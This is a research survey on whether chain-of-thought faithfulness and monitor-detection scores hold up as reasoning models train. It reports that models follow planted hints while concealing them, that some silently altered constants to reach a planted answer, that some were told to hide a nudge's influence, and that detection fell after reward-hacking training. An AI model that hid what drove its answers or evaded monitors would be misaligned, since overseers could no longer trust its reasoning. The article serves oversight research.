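# Does Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Hold as Training Continues?

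## What is chain-of-thought faithfulness and how is it scored?

A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. Suppose 30% of a population own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have four or more. When asked what share of the whole population has four or more, a model may write that it needs 24% of 30%, multiply, and then answer 7.2%. Models often do better on problems with several steps when they write this way, and developers now train some of them, called reasoning models, to write long chains of thought.

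The chain of thought also interests people who want to supervise language models. The answer alone reveals little about how the model reached it, but someone reading the reasoning might catch a mistake, a bias or a plan to cheat. This only works if the reasoning is related to how the model reached its answer, and nothing in the design of a language model guarantees that. Faithfulness is the degree to which the chain of thought reflects what produced the answer. Researchers have several ways to score it, and each score describes a model at one point in its training.

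### Checkpoints and reinforcement learning

Training adjusts a model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, in small steps. A checkpoint is a copy of those weights saved at one point in training, and developers keep many of them. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three intermediate checkpoints of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They are called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3, with a different kind of training between each one and the next.

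Reinforcement learning is a large part of how reasoning models are made. The model produces responses, a reward function scores them, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring responses more likely. Outcome-based reinforcement learning scores only the final answer or output, not the reasoning text. It is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a program can check the answer by comparing it with a known solution or running test cases. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, this way. The reward covered the correctness of the answer and the format of the response, but did not constrain the content of the reasoning. During training, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reasoning also grew steadily longer, although nobody had set out to lengthen it.

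The algorithm behind that result, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), recurs in many later experiments. For each question the model samples a group of responses, say eight. If two are correct and earn a reward of 1 while six earn 0, the group average is 0.25. GRPO then makes the above-average responses likelier and the below-average ones less likely, as *COPO* (2025) explains in its summary of the method. The strength of the push is the advantage,

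A = (r − μ) / σ,

where r is the response's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of rewards in the group. Here it comes to about 1.73 for a correct response and −0.58 for a wrong one. A group of near-identical responses yields almost no advantage in either direction, and learning stalls, a weakness that *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) sets out to repair. Developers often add a KL penalty, a term that charges the model for moving away from a reference model's output probabilities.

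*FIPO* (2026) points out that GRPO applies the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response, regardless of what that token contributed to the result. Because the response includes the reasoning, a reward that depends only on the answer still changes the reasoning. Any text that came before a correct answer becomes more likely, whether or not it described how the model reached that answer.

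### Faithfulness is not monitorability

The standard definition of faithfulness comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 work on explanations in language processing. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) quotes their definition of a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Under this definition, faithfulness depends on how the text relates to the model's computation, regardless of how a reader judges the text.

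Monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought can predict a given property of the model's behaviour, such as whether a misleading remark in the prompt influenced its answer or whether it cheated on the tests for its code. The reader, called a monitor, is usually a second language model and sometimes a person.

A chain of thought can be faithful and still mislead a monitor. Suppose a model reviews a program, wrongly concludes that it has a security flaw, and accurately writes down the reasoning that led there. The text is faithful, but a monitor that lacks the expertise to see the error will approve the review. Text can also help a monitor without explaining the model's computation. For example, a model might always open with the same stock phrase when it is about to follow a hint. The phrase explains nothing about the computation, but a monitor that has noticed the pattern can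 use it to predict correctly every time that the model will follow the hint.

Experiments come close to both cases. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight model, looks for vulnerabilities in code. It identified a direction in the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes) that was associated with the written step of identifying a vulnerability. Suppressing this direction changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for randomly chosen directions. The difference was of borderline statistical significance, so it is modest evidence that the written step was connected to the verdict. A jury of three language models then received the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and judged whether each analysis was correct, partially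 correct or incorrect. The jury matched the human label in 42% of cases, while always choosing the most common label would have matched it in 53%. In one case, all three models accepted a claim that null characters inside a string would cause a buffer overflow. The overflow could not happen that way because the C functions in question all stop at the same null character.

In a companion study by Li and colleagues, the prompt claimed that an expert favoured a wrong option, and a monitor had to judge whether this claim had changed the model's answer. The monitor was right on all 22 cases in a balanced set, but so was a rule that looked only at the final answer. Seven attempts to find a compact location in the network where the cue affected the answer failed, so it remains unknown whether the reasoning was faithful. Together, the two studies show that a good monitoring result is poor evidence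 of faithfulness and that a bad one may reflect only the monitor's limitations. Neither study proves that any chain of thought is faithful or unfaithful.

Researchers define monitorability differently, which makes results harder to compare. Li and colleagues treat it as always relative to a class of monitors and a baseline. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) define it as a property of the tested model that doesn't depend on the monitor's ability, and they include faithfulness in the definition. Li and colleagues' usage seems safer because every published score comes from a particular monitor.

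### Hint tests

In a hint test, researchers add a cue to the prompt and, if the answer changes, check whether the reasoning mentions the cue's influence. Turpin and colleagues ran an early version in 2023. According to Lanham and colleagues, worked examples in the prompt biased the model into giving a particular answer, and its reasoning gave a different explanation for that answer without mentioning the examples.

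*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint. The researchers then pick another option at random and ask again with a hint that points to it, such as a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor thinks it is the answer. They keep only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option. A second language model then reads the reasoning and decides whether it mentions the hint. The reasoning counts as faithful if it does and unfaithful if it doesn't.

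For three small models on three question sets, the reasoning left out the cue in at least 80% of the switched answers. It left out the cue in nearly all of them when the cue was less conspicuous than a professor's opinion (a line of metadata, or black squares beside the suggested option). Two larger models omitted the cue somewhat less often in some cases, in as few as 65% of switched answers on one question set.

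A result like this shows that the cue made a difference and that the text does not report it. Zaman and Srivastava disagree with earlier work about whether this makes the text unfaithful. They argue that any account in ordinary sentences must compress a computation spread across a large network, so an omission may mean only that the account is incomplete. They replaced reasoning that did not mention the cue with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%, so the text had some effect on the answer. They also took reasoning that was written under the professor hint but did not mention it, and attached it to the original question without the hint. The probability of the hinted answer still rose, which shows that the hint had influenced the answer partly through the text.

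They also sampled repeatedly to see whether the models would eventually mention the cue. With the professor hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. With the less obvious cues, extra attempts made little difference for these small models.

The argument refutes the strong claim that reasoning that doesn't mention a hint has no effect on the answer. It is less reassuring for someone supervising the model, because reasoning that carries a hint's influence without naming it still leaves the reader unaware of the hint. A monitor also normally sees one response to each request, not sixteen. Zaman and Srivastava themselves suggest treating the hint test as a measure of whether the model reports that a known cue changed its answer.

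Scoring can also err in the other direction, because a model may mention a cue without having relied on it, perhaps while checking a finished answer. In the authority study by Li and colleagues, 73% of the selected traces mentioned the expert, but the researchers could not say whether those mentions reflected how the cue had influenced the model. Scores also depend heavily on the model used to detect mentions. The judge that Zaman and Srivastava used agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Overall agreement can stay high when mentions are rare. They repeated their comparisons on cases where no words from the hint appeared, and the findings held.

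The largest gap is one of coverage. A hint test can only look for an influence that a researcher has thought to plant.

### Editing the reasoning

Another family of tests changes the chain of thought but not the prompt. If the answer stays the same however the text is changed, the model was probably not using it. Lanham and colleagues introduced several such tests, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice question sets. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer, inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, reworded the text, or replaced all of it with dots.

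The television problem at the start of this section comes from their work. In one run they changed 24% to 20% partway through the reasoning. The model continued from the false figure, calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. Its answer therefore depended on the written reasoning. This was typical of algebra word problems, where the chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time, which suggests that the model had in effect settled on an answer before writing any reasoning.

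The other edits tested more unusual explanations for why a chain of thought helps. Dots in place of the reasoning did not raise accuracy, so the extra computing time that a longer text allows could not explain the benefit. Rewording the text barely lowered accuracy, which is evidence against a hidden code in the choice of words. These findings date from 2023 and come from a model without today's long reasoning training, so the methods are now more useful than the percentages.

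If editing the reasoning changes the answer, the model uses that text, but the text may still be an incomplete or false account of how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model follows a professor's hint and writes a plausible argument for the hinted option without mentioning the professor. Deleting the argument may well change the answer, so the reasoning would pass the editing test, which checks whether the text affects the answer, but fail the hint test, which checks whether the text reports a particular cause. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning is unfaithful either. Lanham and colleagues note that an explanation written after the conclusion is fixed could still be accurate, and that nobody can confirm what the edits suggest without a separate view of the model's internal process. The model may also be reacting partly to the unfamiliarity of the edited text, which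 it would not have written itself.

### Predicting behaviour from the reasoning

The remaining family of methods tests what a reader can do with the reasoning. In one version, the reader uses it to predict what the model would do on a different input. If a chain of thought presents some fact in the prompt as decisive, researchers can change that fact and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful chain of thought as one that matches the model's behaviour on both the original and the altered prompt. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) also classes such tests under faithfulness.

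In the other version, which measures monitorability, a monitor reads the chain of thought and flags some behaviour in the response at hand. The researchers know the truth from elsewhere: they planted the hint and saw the answer change, or they ran the code against its tests. Two rates then describe the monitor. The true positive rate is the share of cases with the behaviour that it flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without the behaviour that it leaves alone. Xiong and colleagues multiply the two into a single score, called g-mean²:

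g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

Multiplying the true positive rate by the true negative rate penalises a monitor that raises one at the expense of the other. A monitor that flags everything has a true positive rate of 1 and a true negative rate of 0, so it scores 0. One that flags at random with probability p scores p(1 − p), which never exceeds 0.25. Xiong and colleagues also exclude any test in which the planted cue changes the model's output in fewer than 5% of cases, since there would be too little to detect. Other researchers adjust the formula for misbehaviour that would have occurred anyway.

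The main attraction of this test is that it comes closest to what a supervisor needs, but it is also the easiest to pass for the wrong reasons. Yan and Hewitt point out that when the reasoning repeats a cue from the prompt, a monitor can succeed by matching the two. Such a monitor might fail to detect a motive that the model picked up in training and that appears nowhere in the prompt. In the authority study, a rule that did not use the reasoning matched the perfect score. A monitoring score therefore supports a claim about the chain of thought only if it beats what a monitor could achieve without the chain of thought.

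### A worked example

In a hypothetical test of 200 questions, adding a hint changes 80 answers to the hinted option and leaves the other 120 unchanged. The switch rate, which is the share of answers that the hint changes, is 80 out of 200, or 40%.

The hint test excludes the 120 unchanged answers and uses only the 80 that changed. The reasoning acknowledges the hint in 30 of them, so the admission rate is 30/80 = 37.5%.

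A monitor reads all 200 chains of thought and flags those in which it believes the hint changed the answer:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint changed the answer | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Hint did not change the answer | 12 | 108 | 120 |

Its true positive rate is 60/80 = 0.75 and its true negative rate is 108/120 = 0.90, so its g-mean² is 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675.

The monitor caught 60 cases although the reasoning admitted the hint in only 30, so at least 30 of its correct flags were based on something other than an admission. It may have responded to strained arguments for an unlikely option, or it may have compared the hint with the final answer and hardly used the reasoning. The score does not distinguish between these possibilities. A stricter monitor that flagged only the 30 open admissions, with no false positives, would score 0.375 × 1.00 = 0.375 on the same text from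 the same model.

Both 37.5% and 0.675 describe the checkpoint that wrote those 200 responses, and further training changes the model's weights. Ordinary test scores can rise or fall as training continues. Guo and colleagues report that AIME accuracy rose from 59.0% at Dev1 to 74.0% at Dev2, 78.1% at Dev3 and 79.8% in the finished DeepSeek-R1. Over the same checkpoints, the share of correct answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 17.8% to 28.2%, fell to 24.9% and then rose to 30.1%. A developer who measures faithfulness at one checkpoint, trains further and releases the result without measuring again does not know whether the earlier score still holds.

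## When can scores from two checkpoints be compared?

Suppose the developer in the worked example measures again after more training. At the first checkpoint, the hint changed 80 of 200 answers, and the reasoning admitted this in 30 cases, or 37.5%. At the second, the hint changes 50 answers, and the reasoning admits it in 12 cases, or 24%. The model may have become less candid, or the admission rate may have fallen because it covers only the answers that the hint changes, and training can alter which answers those are without altering how the model writes about them.

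### The hint stops working on some questions

Suppose the 80 switched answers came from two groups of questions. On 40 unfamiliar questions, the model did not know the answer and usually said it had used the hint. On 40 familiar ones, it had a fair idea of the answer but followed the hint anyway and seldom admitted it. Further training then teaches the model the answers to 30 of the unfamiliar questions, so the hint no longer changes its answer on those questions.

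| | Admissions before | Admissions after |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar questions | 24 of 40 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Familiar questions | 6 of 40 (15%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| All switched answers | 30 of 80 (37.5%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |

The faithfulness rate within each group is unchanged, yet the overall rate has dropped by 13.5 points. If training had removed the familiar questions instead, the overall rate would have risen. The direction of the error depends on which questions drop out, so the switch rate alone is not enough to correct for it. The problem is hard to avoid because most training aims to make the model more accurate, and a wrong hint can often change a more accurate model's answer on fewer questions.

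### The model would have given the answer anyway

Higher accuracy causes a different problem when the hint points to an answer that the model sometimes gives without it. Some of the hinted answers then owe nothing to the hint, and a monitor is right to find no trace of its influence in their reasoning. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, worked out how far this can distort a detection rate. Let p₁ be the share of responses that give the hinted answer when the hint is present, and p₀ the share that give it when the hint is absent. Of the hinted answers in the first condition, at least the fraction

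R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

would not have occurred without the hint. If the monitor flags a share D of all the hinted answers, its detection rate on those that the hint really caused lies between

(D + R − 1) / R and D / R,

where the lower bound cannot go below 0 or the upper bound above 1. The upper bound assumes that as many flags as possible fell on answers caused by the hint. The lower bound assumes that as many as possible fell on the others. According to Fu and colleagues, the upper bound is identical to an adjusted detection rate that Guan and colleagues proposed in 2025.

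Suppose the hints in a test are sometimes correct. At the first checkpoint, p₁ is 0.5, p₀ is 0.1 and the monitor flags 60% of the hinted answers. R is then 0.8, and the true detection rate lies between 0.50 and 0.75. After more training, the model reaches the hinted answer unaided more often, so p₀ rises to 0.25, while p₁ and the share of flagged answers stay the same. R falls to 0.5, and the bounds become 0.20 and 1. A developer who published only the upper bound would report an improvement from 0.75 to 1, although the monitor still flags 60% of the hinted answers and may be catching a smaller share of those caused by the hint.

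Fu and colleagues saw this disagreement when they trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, to describe the role of hints in its reasoning. On logic problems with a suggested answer, the upper-bound score rose by 12.45 points while the lower-bound score fell by 6.22. The bounds are closer when the hints are always wrong, because an accurate model rarely gives the hinted answer without the hint. As p₀ approaches zero, both bounds converge on the share that the monitor flags.

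### The monitor changes

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three methods to score the same reasoning from 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer of one of 12 open-weight models. One classifier searched for 38 text patterns, such as a phrase crediting a professor, and found an acknowledgement of the hint in 74.4% of cases. The figure rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models also voted on the cases that the patterns had missed. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the hint served as a reason for the answer in 69.7% of cases.

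Much of the disagreement was about what counts as an acknowledgement. For sycophancy hints, which appeal to somebody's opinion, the pipeline with the panel classified 97.3% of cases as faithful, while Sonnet classified 53.9% as faithful. Only the pipeline classified 883 of the cases as faithful, and only Sonnet classified 2 as faithful. The models had nearly always mentioned the opinion, but Sonnet often judged that the answer did not rest on it. For hints that exposed a grader's expected answer, the two figures differed by only 2.9 percentage points.

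A developer who changes monitors midway through training cannot make the scores comparable by applying a fixed correction. The gap between the pipeline's scores and Sonnet's ranged from 30.6 points in one direction to 9.1 in the other, depending on the model. The ranking also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B falling from first under the pipeline to seventh under Sonnet and OLMo-3.1-32B rising from ninth to third. Two checkpoints of one model probably differ less than two models from different developers, but training that changes the style of the reasoning could still affect one monitor's scores more than another's. For example, if a model learned to mention a hint, dismiss it and follow it anyway, its score would fall sharply under a monitor that looks for reliance but stay the same under one that looks for mentions.

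Differences of forty points or more between conditions survived a change of monitor in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026), but a near-tie became a large gap. Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested how irrelevant details in a prompt, which they call nudges, affect the choices of seven reasoning models. Each nudge was either a casual aside or an instruction to act on the detail and conceal having done so. They then rescored the same reasoning with five combinations of judge model and prompt. In everyday choices between two options, detection ranged from 4% to 23% for casual nudges and from 51% to 83% for instructed ones, so every monitor caught the casual nudges less often. In coding tasks, the original monitor caught 93% of casual nudges and 94% of instructed ones. With a monitor that had to quote its evidence first,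 the rates were 79% and 44%.

### Small effects drop out

Researchers often discard cases in which the cue had little effect, and training can move cases across the cutoff. Xiong and colleagues require a switch rate of at least 5%, so a test that goes from 6% to 4% between checkpoints drops out of their average. The average can then change even if every remaining test keeps the same score.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland also asked models to rate essays, job candidates, patients and poems from 1 to 10. They kept a nudge only if it caused a statistically significant shift of at least half a point in the mean rating. When they told the models to concentrate on substance, the number of nudges that passed, summed over the seven models, fell from 481 to 415. For Grok 3 Mini, it fell from 58 to 32. Detection dropped from 57% to 25%, but the two percentages describe different sets of ratings. Further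 training could also reduce the number of nudges that pass. If models seldom mention the weakest influences, discarding those would raise the score.

A filter is still better than a score based on very few cases. In the coding tasks with explicit instructions, the models followed the instruction about 99% of the time, which left only 15 cases for estimating the true negative rate. The monitor wrongly flagged all 15, which would have made g-mean² zero. The 95% confidence interval for the true negative rate ran from 0 to 20.4%, and Duzan and Cooper Stickland reported no g-mean² for that condition.

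### Detection rates in OLMo and GPT-OSS

The same study contains one of the few published tables that follow a detection rate through reinforcement learning. It uses checkpoints that Golechha and colleagues released in 2026 from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Both models had been trained on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Duzan and Cooper Stickland gave each checkpoint their coding test, in which a model chooses a library and writes a short program with it. The prompt may mention in passing that the maintainers of the model's usual library treat contributors badly, or that a colleague likes another library. The detection rate is the share of library changes, or switches, in which the monitor finds the remark's influence in the reasoning.

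The last column shows the share of all runs in which the remark worked and the monitor did not detect this. It is the switch rate multiplied by the share that the monitor missed.

| Checkpoint | Switch rate | Detection rate | Missed switches, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo before reinforcement learning | 41% | 75% | 10% |
| OLMo, step 20 | 28% | 75% | 7% |
| OLMo, step 100 | 28% | 42% | 16% |
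| OLMo, step 480 | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| OLMo, step 1,000 | 19% | 33% | 13% |
| OLMo, step 1,200 | 22% | 25% | 17% |
| GPT-OSS before reinforcement learning | 77% | 88% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS, step 200 | 64% | 93% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS, step 350 | 68% | 94% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS, step 400 | 59% | 92% | 5% |

OLMo's detection rate fell by two thirds while its switch rate roughly halved. GPT-OSS also switched less often as training went on, but its detection rate stayed between 88% and 94%. A lower switch rate therefore does not always come with a lower detection rate.

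How much of OLMo's decline could be chance depends on the number of switches behind each percentage. For a rate p measured on n switches, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With 200 runs at each checkpoint, a switch rate of 41% would give 82 switches and a margin of about ±9 points on the first detection rate. A switch rate of 22% would give 44 switches and a margin of about ±13 points on the last. Assuming 200 runs is generous, because the test's eight tasks and eleven nudges make at most 88 combinations. With one run of each, the margins would be about ±14 and ±19 points. They would be wider still if results on the same task are correlated, as they probably are.

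Even so, a fall of 50 points is too large to be explained by sampling error alone. It is less clear whether OLMo's reasoning became less faithful or the remaining switches were harder to detect. If training had only removed some of the original switches and left the reasoning on the others unchanged, the share of runs with an undetected switch could not have risen above its initial 10%. It ended at about 17%, which counts against that explanation, but with 200 runs the margin on this difference is about ±7 points, so the rise might be noise. Between steps 20 and 100, the switch rate stayed at 28% while detection fell from 75% to 42%. That looks more like a real change in the reasoning, although the remark may have caused switches on different tasks at the two checkpoints. A list of which combinations switched at each checkpoint would largely settle this.

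Duzan and Cooper Stickland call the OLMo trend suggestive and describe the whole exercise as an illustration, because the checkpoints were few, the samples were small, and training on reward hacking may have little to do with sensitivity to stray remarks. The two models are also hard to compare, since they differ greatly in size and the GPT-OSS checkpoints stop at step 400.

### Following the same questions through training

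Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, avoided most of these problems by asking every checkpoint the same questions and reporting the results for each question. Their models use latent reasoning, which means they carry out intermediate steps in their hidden states (the internal vectors they compute) and pass those states from one step to the next without turning them into words.

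The test was ProsQA, a set of puzzles made of statements such as "every A is a B". The model must decide which of two categories an item belongs to by following a chain of statements. Jin and colleagues rewrote one statement in each puzzle to make the chain lead to the other category, then checked with a search program whether the correct answer had changed. It had changed in 405 of the 500 puzzles. The other 95 had alternative chains that kept the original answer true after any single edit.

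A model that follows the chain should give the original answer to the original puzzle and the opposite answer to the edited one. Joint correctness is the share of the 405 pairs on which it does both. Dividing by accuracy on the original puzzles gives

counterfactual responsiveness = joint correctness / accuracy,

the share of originally correct answers that change as they should after the edit.

The main subject was COCONUT, a training method that starts with written steps and replaces them one at a time with hidden states. With GPT-2, a model of 124 million parameters, it replaced one more step every five epochs (passes through the training data) until it had replaced six. Between epochs 11 and 20, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% and responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. The counts on the 405 pairs show how this happened:

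| Epoch | Original correct | Both correct | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 275 | 198 | 72% |
| 15 | 322 | 220 | 68% |
| 16 | 339 | 128 | 38% |
| 20 | 367 | 104 | 28% |
| 48 | 391 | 65 | 17% |

A ratio like this can fall just because its denominator grows. If the model had learned new puzzles but could not yet handle their edited versions, responsiveness would have dropped with no loss of ability. That can't be the whole explanation, because the number of pairs with both answers correct (middle column) fell from 220 to 65. Accuracy on all the edited puzzles, regardless of how the model had answered the originals, also fell from 60.7% to 27.9% between epochs 11 and 20.

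Jin and colleagues tested whether the model simply handled edited text badly, using 345 of the puzzles with edits that left the correct answer unchanged. Between epochs 15 and 48, accuracy on these rose from 79% to 97%, while accuracy on the answer-changing edits fell from 63% to 21%. The model was increasingly ignoring the edits, which helps when the correct answer stays the same and hurts when it changes. However, this control cannot exclude the possibility that the model had trouble only with edits that changed the answer.

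Responsiveness fell most steeply between epochs 15 and 16, when COCONUT replaced the third written step. Resampling the 405 pairs gave a drop of 24 to 37 points. Two more training runs with different random seeds had drops of 45 and 39 points at the same stage. To separate the effect of the replacement from that of further training, Jin and colleagues started another run from epoch 15 and delayed the replacement by six epochs. Responsiveness stayed between 64% and 69% for those six epochs, then fell to 44% in the first epoch after the replacement.

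They tried to reduce the loss after finding where it occurred. In one run, each new hidden state had to predict a word from the written step it replaced. Final responsiveness was 30%, compared with 10% in an otherwise identical run, and accuracy was also higher. In another run, they kept mixing in examples with some steps still written out. This made no difference when all the reasoning was hidden, but when the model could write its later steps, responsiveness was 53% rather than 10%, and accuracy was somewhat lower.

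CODI, a second latent method, uses six hidden states from the start of training and learns from a version of itself that writes its steps. Its responsiveness was zero after the first epoch, stayed below 1% through epoch 18 and was 3.8% at the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. Both models look unresponsive at their selected checkpoints, at 17% for COCONUT and 4% for CODI, but those scores alone don't show that COCONUT had lost an ability CODI never had. The contrast appeared again with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, where COCONUT lost 42 points of responsiveness over the same two stages.

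Jin and colleagues also used a test that does not change the prompt. They replaced the hidden states with random noise of the same magnitude and measured how often the answer changed. With COCONUT on ProsQA, this rate fell from 13.9% at epoch 6 to zero at epoch 48, which matches the decline in responsiveness. They then trained COCONUT separately on two versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the version with two answer options, the noise changed 32% of answers early in training and 10% at the end. In the version where the model had to produce the number, the rate rose from 64% to 87%. The difference in format may explain these opposite trends, but the two models also started from different checkpoints, and each result comes from a single run.

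These results are not evidence that written reasoning becomes less faithful with training, because COCONUT and CODI reason in hidden steps that leave no text for a monitor to read. A comparison GPT-2 model that wrote out its steps stayed near 70% responsiveness throughout, although it learned by imitating worked solutions and not by reinforcement learning. High responsiveness would not prove faithfulness either, since a shortcut could produce it. The study is useful here for its method, because testing fixed questions at frequent checkpoints revealed a loss that rising accuracy had hidden.

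### Four training stages of OLMo-3

Dhoot, a fellow of the Second Look Fellowship, applied a similar approach to written reasoning in a LessWrong post. He used four checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model, each taken after a different training stage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example responses. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then trains it on pairs of responses in which one is preferred, and the last stage is RLVR.

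Dhoot tested every checkpoint on the same 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and sampled 20 responses per question. He planted a wrong answer as a hint in a block of metadata above each question. He used only questions that the pretrained model had answered correctly without the hint in at least two of four attempts. When a response gave the hinted answer, a language model judged whether its reasoning concealed the hint's influence.

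The pretrained model followed the hint in about one response in ten and had the highest concealment rate of the four checkpoints. After SFT, it followed the hint nearly twice as often, but concealment fell to 43%, the lowest rate. After DPO, it followed the hint slightly less often, and concealment rose above 50% again. After RLVR, it followed the hint least often, and concealment stayed about the same. The rates moved in broadly the same directions in a smaller check with 60 questions from GPQA, a harder science test. A faithfulness score from the SFT checkpoint would therefore have overstated the released model's faithfulness. Most of the rise in concealment after SFT came during DPO, before reinforcement learning began.

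The high concealment rate at the start is mostly an artefact. About 85% of the pretrained model's concealing responses were long, rambling text that often repeated the question and did not address the metadata. Another 9% gave the answer before the reasoning, and 6% contained no reasoning. The pretrained model also needed a different prompt, with three worked examples, because it had not yet learned to follow instructions. Much of the apparent gain in candour from SFT probably comes from the model learning to write its reasoning in the expected place.

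The comparison between SFT and DPO is more informative. After SFT, about half of the responses that Dhoot analysed worked out the right answer, pointed out that the metadata disagreed, and then switched to the answer planted in the metadata. After DPO, many changed a constant or a sign without acknowledging it to reach the planted answer, or reinterpreted the question to fit it. These proportions come from another language model's reading of the transcripts, which Dhoot checked by hand.

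After RLVR, responses that followed the hint tended not to cite the planted answer, and often cited a neighbouring metadata item instead, such as the reported success rate. Whether that counts as admitting the hint depends on the monitor's instructions. This kind of ambiguity also produced the large gaps in Young's results. The concealment rate covers only the responses that followed the hint, and that set was different at every stage. Dhoot presents the work as a case study of one model family with one kind of hint. The four checkpoints come from a single training history, so another run of the same stages might behave differently.

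### How to track a score through training

These studies suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to know whether a faithfulness score has changed.

1. Fix the questions, hints, sampling settings and monitor before training starts, and use them unchanged at every checkpoint. Keep all the responses. If the monitor has to be replaced later, the new one can then score the old reasoning as well. It helps to run two monitors from the outset, one that looks for any mention of the hint and one that looks for reliance on it, to see whether the trend depends on the definition.

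2. Report the numerator and the denominator. A reader needs to know how many questions the model answered, how many answers the hint changed, how many of those the monitor flagged and how many cases a filter removed. The counts also show whether the test was large enough. When detection rates are near 50%, it takes about 190 switched answers at each checkpoint to measure the difference between them to within 10 points. At OLMo's final switch rate of 22%, that would mean nearly 900 questions.

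3. Recalculate the score on the questions where the hint changes the answer at both checkpoints. In the example that opened this section there are 50 such questions, and the admission rate on them is 24% both times. The common subset leaves out questions on which the hint has started or stopped working, so the full result should appear beside it. Whether an answer switches is also partly luck, and several samples per question make membership of the subset less arbitrary.

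4. Include controls. Asking every question without the hint at each checkpoint gives p₀, and with it the bounds that Fu and colleagues derived. To find the cause of a change, start a second training run from the same checkpoint and alter only the suspected factor, as Jin and colleagues did when they postponed the replacement of a written step.

5. Repeat the training with several seeds. The three COCONUT runs all lost responsiveness at the same point, but the size of the loss varied from 31 to 45 points. Confidence intervals from a single run cover the choice of test questions and say nothing about this variation.

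6. Score checkpoints often, especially around a change in the data, the reward or the training method. COCONUT lost nearly half its responsiveness in one epoch out of 50. A measurement at the start and another at the end would have suggested a gradual decline and given no clue to the cause.

7. Add a measure that does not rely on editing the prompt. A hint test has nothing left to score once the model stops following hints, even if its reasoning has become misleading in other ways. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) lists truncating the reasoning and tracing its causal effect on the answer among the alternatives, and both can leave the question as it is. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) pairs g-mean² with a measure of how much the reasoning helps a second model predict the first model's answer to a similar question. That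 requires related questions but no planted hint.

8. Never use the test questions to choose a checkpoint. Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good the chosen checkpoint is, so the choice should rest on separate validation questions and a rule set in advance. The rule matters too. Jin and colleagues selected COCONUT's epoch 48 for its validation accuracy, and by then its responsiveness had fallen to 17%.

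## Do early gains last when only the final answer is rewarded?

Two groups reported in 2025 that outcome-based reinforcement learning made chains of thought easier to monitor for a while, even though it doesn't score the reasoning text. According to Xiong and colleagues, both Chen and colleagues and Guan and colleagues found that monitorability often rose with accuracy early in RLVR, then levelled off or fell. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), a study of models that rate image quality, summarises Chen and colleagues as finding that the training raised accuracy without making the reasoning faithful. The two summaries can both be right, since monitorability can rise while the reasoning remains far from fully faithful.

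If this pattern were general, a developer could measure faithfulness once, after the early gains ended, and expect the score to stay roughly the same. Xiong and colleagues tested how general the pattern is by varying the training data.

### Two models and six training sets

The experiment used Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a smaller model that had learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's responses. Both could already write long chains of thought before the experiment trained them further, so it covers a late part of their training, not when they learned to reason.

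The training data consisted of 5,000 maths problems, 5,000 programming problems, 3,600 science questions and 5,000 instruction-following tasks. In an instruction-following task, a program checks whether the response obeys explicit constraints, such as a word limit. Each model had six separate runs, one on each of the four sets, one on all four together, and one on all but the instruction-following set. Each run lasted 800 GRPO updates. The reward was a task score plus a small bonus for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format.

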